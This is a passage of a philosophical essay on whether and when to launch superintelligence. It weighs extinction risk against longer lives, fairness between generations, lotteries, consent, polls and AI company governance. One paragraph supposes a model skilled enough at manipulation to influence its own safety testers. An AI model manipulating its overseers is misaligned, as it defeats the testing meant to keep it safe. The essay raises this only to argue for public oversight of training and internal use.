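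Readers also questioned whether the choice is between superintelligence and death from old age. If ordinary medical research could give Ruth 40 more years instead of 10, her break-even risk in our example would fall from 83% to 33%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that progress has been slow and that treatments might be too expensive to help most people soon. He said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy can rise despite a large risk. In his fuller models, which include discounting, a much longer life would not always make an immediate launch the best choice.

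### Profits and national advantage

Ruth has a sympathetic reason to want an early launch, because she will soon die without it. The people who decide may have other reasons. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires lived 1,400 years. Averaged over eight billion people, life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and everyone except the billionaires would share the danger and gain nothing.

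Bostrom mentions that the people who launch a successful system might gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves these matters aside. To add them to the example, suppose an executive is 20 and has 60 years left, like Maya. A successful launch would leave the length of his life unchanged but make him so rich that each year was twice as good. At a 20% risk he expects the equivalent of 0.8 × 120 = 96 years, a gain of 36, while Maya still expects to lose 12. His break-even risk is 50%.

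The strength of a complaint can't depend only on how much a person stands to gain or lose. If it did, the executive's complaint against not launching would be three times as strong as Maya's complaint against launching, even though nobody owes him a fortune. Ruth would gain almost the same amount as the executive, but her case for launching is stronger because she needs treatment.

The executive's gain also gives Maya a comparative complaint, which she lacks against Ruth if we count only the years ahead. One remedy is to share the profits. For a launch with a 20% risk to be worthwhile for Maya, her life afterwards would have to be 25% better (1/0.8 = 1.25). At a 50% risk, it would have to be twice as good. The payment would therefore need to be large, and if it comes only after a successful launch, she gets nothing if she dies. Paying people beforehand would avoid that problem, but they would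 have little time to benefit from the money if the catastrophe came soon.

People with private reasons to launch are likely to accept more danger than is good for everyone else. An executive who would also die in a catastrophe has a reason to be careful, but not as careful as the rest of humanity needs. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder warned in 2021 that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

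The same problem arises between countries when one has an advantage. Suppose the leading country would keep the new medicine for its own citizens. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a 40-year-old there gains 8 expected years of life. A 40-year-old elsewhere faces the same risk but loses 8 expected years, because they would have 40 years left even after a success.

A government can answer that a rival would otherwise launch first. If the rival's system has a 25% chance of killing everyone and the government's own has a 20% chance, launching first raises Maya's expectation from 45 years to 48, provided it stops the rival. This is a good defence if nothing else could prevent the rival's launch. But if both countries could agree to stop, she would keep all 60 years. Each government would then be defending a risk that exists partly because of the other, and Maya could complain about both.

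### Drawing lots between launching and waiting

If Maya and Ruth have conflicting interests and neither has a decisive case, perhaps it would be fair to draw lots between launching soon and waiting. Otherwise the decision may depend on the age of whoever is in charge. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum post about the paper, describes Western politics as "something of a gerontocracy", whose leaders would have an extra incentive to rush. Bostrom has the opposite worry, that if the people with influence are never very old or very sick, each new group may have its own reasons for another delay.

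A lottery would give both sides a chance, as a coin toss does for two patients who need the same kidney. But the kidney can go to only one patient, whereas a launch date can fall anywhere between the two sides' choices. Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that success brings 1,400 years of life. By Bostrom's formula, the best delay is about four months for Ruth, when the risk would be about 48%, and nearly 13 years for Maya, when it would be about 13%. The table gives each person's life expectancy in years under these two dates, a coin toss between them and a five-year delay.

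| Person | Launch in 4 months | Launch in 13 years | Coin toss | Launch in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 720 | 996 | 858 | 913 |
| Omar | 718 | 896 | 807 | 875 |
| Ruth | 701 | 348 | 524 | 602 |

All three do better with the five-year delay than with a coin toss between Maya's and Ruth's favourite dates, even though the toss would be perfectly impartial. The early years of waiting remove the most danger, so a moderate delay gives Maya much of what she wants and still leaves Ruth a reasonable chance of living to see the launch. Anyone who prefers the coin toss would have to care more about having equal chances of winning than about what the winner gets.

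The case for a lottery is stronger when no compromise exists. Suppose the only options in our original example are to launch now or never, and the risk is 40%. Maya stands to lose 24 expected years from a launch, and Ruth stands to gain 26. Their claims are nearly equally strong, so Broome's reason for holding a lottery applies. That reason is much weaker at a 20% risk, because Maya would lose 12 expected years and Ruth would gain 38.

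Even then, nobody can undo a launch, but people can always reconsider a decision to wait. If the old could demand a new draw every year after losing, with an even chance of launching each time, there would be a 97% chance of a launch within five draws. A fair lottery would therefore have to bind both sides to its result for a long time, and people in Ruth's position would have to accept that many of them would die before the next draw.

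## Risk imposed without consent

Nobody has the worldwide authority to hold a lottery between launching and waiting and make both sides accept the result. A few companies decide which AI systems to build and when to release them, and almost none of the people who would die if they got it wrong have a say in the decision. Someone could object to this even if the odds were equal and the gamble were worth taking.

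### The driver who asks first

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release the AI model GPT-5 when Häggström wrote in August 2025. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable figures for a new AI model. The taxi puts four lives at risk, not eight billion. The driver asks permission, while Altman has asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman a stronger duty to hold back.

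The example tells us little about consent, because the jump is so bad for the passengers. A passenger with 40 years left would give up 1% of them, or about 210,000 minutes, to save five minutes. To see what consent adds, we need a gamble that is good for the person at risk. Suppose the only passenger is having a heart attack, and the jump would raise her overall chance of survival from 50% to 80%. If she is conscious, the driver should still ask her, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent to an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest. So even if a launch would raise Maya's life expectancy, that alone would not entitle a company to go ahead without asking her.

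### Risks that come to nothing

Suppose the driver jumps without asking, lands safely, and gets everyone there five minutes early. Do the passengers have anything to complain about? The answer matters for extinction because people will be around to complain only if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options and so reduces their autonomy. For example, if there is a trap on one of three paths through a wood, a walker who happens to take another path is unharmed but had only two safe paths to choose from. A risk of extinction is like a trap on every path, since people can't avoid it by living differently.

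But if the trap had rusted solid and could never have closed, all three paths would have been safe, and whoever set it would have taken nothing away from the walker. The first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, was such a case. Beforehand, Manhattan Project physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and we now know it was impossible.

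A defender of Oberdiek's view can answer that we should judge safety by what people could know at the time. This seems right for deciding whether to blame someone, because officials who gamble on a danger they can't rule out behave just as badly if the danger turns out not to exist. It is less convincing as an account of complaints. A person's complaint has to rest on how the decision affected them, and it is hard to say how the risk of ignition affected anyone who never heard of it.

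Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm offer a different explanation in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022). They argue that some ways of imposing risk are wrong because they involve domination, which means having power over others without adequate checks on its use. On this account, even though the driver landed safely, his passengers can complain that he was free to gamble with their lives as he pleased. The account also explains the rusted trap better, because the person who set it was free to endanger walkers whether or not the trap worked.

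Domination can't be the whole explanation, though. A company that could launch a dangerous system but holds back has as much unchecked power over people as one that launches it, yet launching it is surely worse. And a workman who carelessly drops a brick from a scaffold wrongs the people below without having any lasting power over them. Domination is better understood as grounds for objecting to who controls a risk, which people can do in addition to objecting to the risk itself.

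In the blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker objects that people who condemn AI development for risking lives may be hypocritical, since we might run somebody over when we drive to work or give someone the flu by talking to them. He is right that an act can be permissible even though it might kill someone. But drivers mostly expose one another to similar dangers, benefit from the same roads, and follow traffic laws they can vote to change. An AI company imposes risk on billions of people who impose no comparable risk on it, and many of them may get little in return.

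### Acceptable risks and repeated risks

Häggström doesn't think we need permission for every risk either. He would not object if the taxi driver tried a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident. Even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War, so there must be some level below which a risk of extinction gives nobody a serious complaint.

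Even a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI model will kill eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not conclude that releasing the model would be wrong, because decision theorists disagree about whether we can trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Including the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future would raise the expected loss to 10 billion lives, but Häggström considers it unnecessary to count them when AI might kill everyone now alive.

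The same risk looks much smaller from one person's point of view. Someone with 40 years left loses about 21 minutes of life expectancy, and a useful product could easily be worth that to them. Both figures are correct, so the case against a release at this level of risk depends mainly on whether we may add up small expected losses across billions of people.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines the "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, because AI might save us from the many other threats we face. Häggström declines to name a figure, but says his is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he thinks is well above 10%. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

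Aaronson's 2% limit applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately, because every new version of GPT, Claude or Gemini could then add another 2% risk. If each one did, and the risks were independent, the chance that humanity survives *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of releases at 2% each | Chance that humanity survives | Chance of extinction |
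|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 35 | 49% | 51% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |

To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. Someone who agreed to a single release at 2% would not have agreed to the much larger total risk from 35 such releases.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the methods for controlling AI fail for every model, and otherwise they work for every model. If humanity survives the first release, the later ones are safe, so the total risk stays at 2%. The truth probably lies between this case and full independence. But later models are more capable, so surviving the release of a weak model is little evidence that a stronger one is safe. Häggström made a similar point about safety testing in 2025, attributing its apparent success mostly to the limited abilities of the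 models up to that point.

### What risk the public would accept

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians comes closest to measuring the public's Faust parameter. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, accepting a 1% risk would give a person with 40 years left 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 expected years, about 19 more than refusing.

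Some respondents may have doubted that anyone could deliver the benefits, and others may have been thinking of their children. People could also have taken a "catastrophic" risk to mean something less than extinction. The answer still gives some support to Häggström's guess that most people would reject even a 1% risk in exchange for a far longer life. Half of the respondents falls short of most, but the survey offered them only 20 extra years.

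According to Noetel, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. A 50-year delay would come too late for most adults to benefit from the technology, so its supporters were probably not thinking only of their own life expectancy.

The survey also found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel calculates from expert forecasts that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous. Since flying causes about 150 deaths a year, that is equivalent to 600,000 deaths a year, or five airliners crashing every day. His comparison spreads the deaths from a possible catastrophe evenly over many years. This is fair for comparing expected deaths, but it doesn't show whether people would tolerate a shared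 risk of catastrophe more or less readily than separate crashes with the same average toll.

American pollsters mostly ask about policy rather than a level of risk. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The pollsters described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told people that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Of the respondents, 64% said that nobody should ever develop it, or that developers should first confirm that it can be controlled and made safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Ending disease, ageing and death was seen as a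 good reason to develop it by 58%, and 66% saw possible extinction as a good reason not to.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four views about what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

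These polls are good evidence that most Americans do not support the present pace, but they don't measure what probability of extinction Americans would accept. Someone who wants AI to be "safe" first might accept a one-in-a-million risk or refuse any risk at all.

### Individual and collective consent

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People can refuse to board a plane or take a drug, but they cannot opt out of a technology that might kill everyone.

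Medicine protects that freedom through informed consent. A doctor explains a treatment and its risks, and the patient may refuse. If we required the same consent for a risk to all of humanity, each person would have a veto. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, and one would be enough to block the risk. Häggström says that universal vetoes would have prevented the technological progress that has made the world so much richer. But he also quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who says that anything weaker would not be informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

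A veto could also block risks that we ought to take. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless a government tries an untested way to deflect it. If one person vetoes the attempt, everyone dies, including billions who wanted it. A rule that requires unanimous consent to action but no consent to inaction favors inaction. Ruth, at 70, could object that nobody asked for her consent to waiting. Her objection is weaker than Maya's objection to a launch, because waiting leaves Ruth with a danger she already faces, while a launch creates a new one for Maya. But if every option needed everyone's consent, none would be permissible.

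It is also hard to inform people about a risk that nobody knows. This problem is less serious, because patients can consent to an experimental treatment with unknown side effects if the doctor is honest about the uncertainty. A company seeking consent on the same terms would have to admit that it did not know how likely its product was to kill everyone.

When a patient is unconscious and needs urgent treatment, doctors act on the assumption that the patient would consent if asked. Perhaps the same reasoning could justify imposing a risk on people without their consent. But most adults can answer for themselves, and the Australian survey suggests that many would refuse.

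Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit decisions on this scale. He thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition being met. He adds that the companies would need such consent even if there were no danger of extinction, since their success could disrupt every part of the labour market.

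Voters don't give this kind of consent in an election just because they have heard of the risk. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If people who expect extinction choose a candidate for other reasons, the winner can't claim that those voters accepted the risk. A referendum on a specific proposal would show more clearly whether voters consent to it.

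An American vote would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Häggström wants the United States to regulate its AI companies first and binding international agreements to follow soon after. This order makes sense for limits on dangerous AI, because the leading companies are American and the United States does not need other countries' agreement to protect them. It would make much less sense for a decision to accept the risk, since American voters have no authority to accept it for anybody else.

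Even a worldwide vote would not give people the protection that patients have. If 60% of humanity accepted a 2% risk, 3.2 billion people would face it against their will. But they would have had as much influence over the decision as anyone else, which is valuable even to people who lose the vote.

### A claim to a say

We have applied Broome's theory of fairness to survival and to chances of survival, but we can also apply it to influence over a decision. If everyone has an equal claim to a say in whether to run a risk, and only a few people get one, the others can complain of unfairness. Giving them the same odds of death doesn't answer that complaint, because a chance of survival is a different good from a say in the decision. Suppose two sisters eat the same dinner every Friday, but one of them always chooses the restaurant. The other can complain that she never gets to choose, even though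 her dinner is no worse.

The table shows four ways to decide whether to run a risk that would kill everyone or no one.

| Who decides | Equal odds of death | Equal say | Who has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few executives | Yes | No | The executives |
| One person chosen by lot | Yes | Only an equal chance of one | One person |
| Everyone, by voting | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| A coin toss | Yes | Yes | Nobody |

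A coin toss is perfectly fair in Broome's sense, because everyone equally lacks a say. But it leaves everyone's claim to a say unmet, just as a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves everyone's claim to life unmet. People can also complain of unequal control, because Altman can delay a release by OpenAI and most people can't. They would have no such complaint if nobody really decided, which Altman came close to suggesting in 2019 when he said, in a remark Häggström quotes, that "technology happens because it is possible".

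Choosing one person by lot would give each of us a one-in-eight-billion chance of deciding for everyone. A lottery is the fairest way to give a kidney to one of two patients because they can't share it, but people can share a decision by voting. If eight billion people vote, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, your vote has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of deciding the result. Real votes are rarely so evenly balanced, so the chance would usually be much smaller. But everyone would still have a say, so there is no need to settle for an equal chance of having one.

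Being affected by a decision, even deeply, is not enough to give someone a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The woman, however, is deciding what to do with her own life. The executives of an AI company may own their technology, but they are also deciding whether to risk other people's lives, so Nozick's example doesn't show that those people have no claim to a say.

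The claims may also be unequal. If people with more to lose are owed more influence, Maya might deserve more votes than Ruth. We can see that the present arrangement is unfair without settling how many more. An executive who would die along with everyone else has roughly as much at stake as anyone of the same age, so it is hard to see how the executive's claim could be strong enough to justify giving other people no say.

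The executives and their engineers know more about AI than most voters. In Broome's example of a dangerous mission, a candidate's talents are a good reason to send her but do not weaken her claim to stay behind. Similarly, expertise is a reason to let someone decide, but it doesn't strengthen their claim to decide. Letting experts choose could be right overall and still be somewhat unfair to everyone else.

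The unfairness of having no say also matters much less than survival. If an unelected official secretly shut down a system that was about to kill everyone, people would have little reason to regret the lack of a vote. And a fair vote could approve a terrible gamble, so giving everyone an equal say answers one complaint about a risk without showing that the risk is acceptable.

### Delegating the decision

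Most people have no say in deciding whether a new airliner is safe enough to fly, and few mind. Legislatures set up regulators to make such decisions, and voters choose the legislators. A regulator has far more influence than a passenger over each decision, but the passenger has as much influence as any other voter over who holds that power and under what rules. If acceptable institutions made decisions about AI in the same way, unequal influence over each decision would not necessarily be unfair.

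This reply is good in principle, but it doesn't justify decisions by people whom nobody authorised to make them. Delegation also depends on the power to take a decision back. After a plane crash, voters can replace the politicians responsible, and the politicians can replace the regulator. Nobody can do that after extinction, so any checks have to work before the risk is taken.

The surveys suggest that Americans would be willing to delegate decisions about advanced AI. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop it, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing the technology came fourth, though respondents who knew least about AI put them first. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted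 to require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

The Trinity test shows how weak a form of consent delegation can be. The Manhattan Project was a government programme under an elected president, so the people in charge had some public authority. But they worked in secret, so voters could not object to a danger they knew nothing about. People in other countries had not even elected the government that ran the test.

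Häggström quotes a report in which three physicists found ignition of the atmosphere unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". He treats the Trinity test as a decision to go ahead despite that remaining doubt. But the report is from 1946, so it isn't evidence of what the officials had read in July 1945. His comparison with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is better supported. In 2023 the company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and released it while acknowledging that fully characterising these risks would take further research.

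AI companies have a weaker defence than the officials of 1945 had. The physicists thought that a catastrophe was very unlikely, whereas Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk from AI at 10% or more. A better calculation could settle the physicists' question permanently, but the safety of AI systems has to be assessed again with every more capable model. The companies also discuss the danger in public, so they can't claim that wartime secrecy prevents them from asking anyone for consent.

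AI companies still largely decide for themselves what is safe to release. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Häggström describes it, the company tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and followed its own rules about what it could deploy at each level of risk. Rules that a company can rewrite give little reassurance to the people exposed to the risk.

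Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of its investors. In 2023 it publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that would gain the power to choose a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trust may make the board less likely to put profit before safety, which would benefit everyone at risk. But it doesn't give those people a say, because they can't choose or remove the trustees. Giving shareholders more power wouldn't solve this problem either, because influence would then depend on how many shares people could afford.

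Some people who worked at the companies have doubted that the companies take enough care. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Holding back a release may not be enough either, because a model could be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. Asking the public before a release would then be too late. Häggström makes a similar point about safety tests, which require staff to use a model before they know what it can do. A model that was good enough at manipulating people could influence the testers. People's claim to a say would then have to cover the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release.

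The companies' history also weakens the idea that the rest of us should be content to let them decide. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI was started partly because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. These founders were unwilling to leave the decision to others with supposedly good intentions. The rest of us can't start a rival company, but we can reasonably object on the same grounds.

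Legislators could take the decision away from the companies. In September 2026, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. An American ban would give people in other countries no more say than they have now, but it would not expose them to a new danger, so Congress would have less need for their permission. People in Ruth's position could still object that the ban took away their best chance of a longer life, and Congress would owe them a hearing before passing it.
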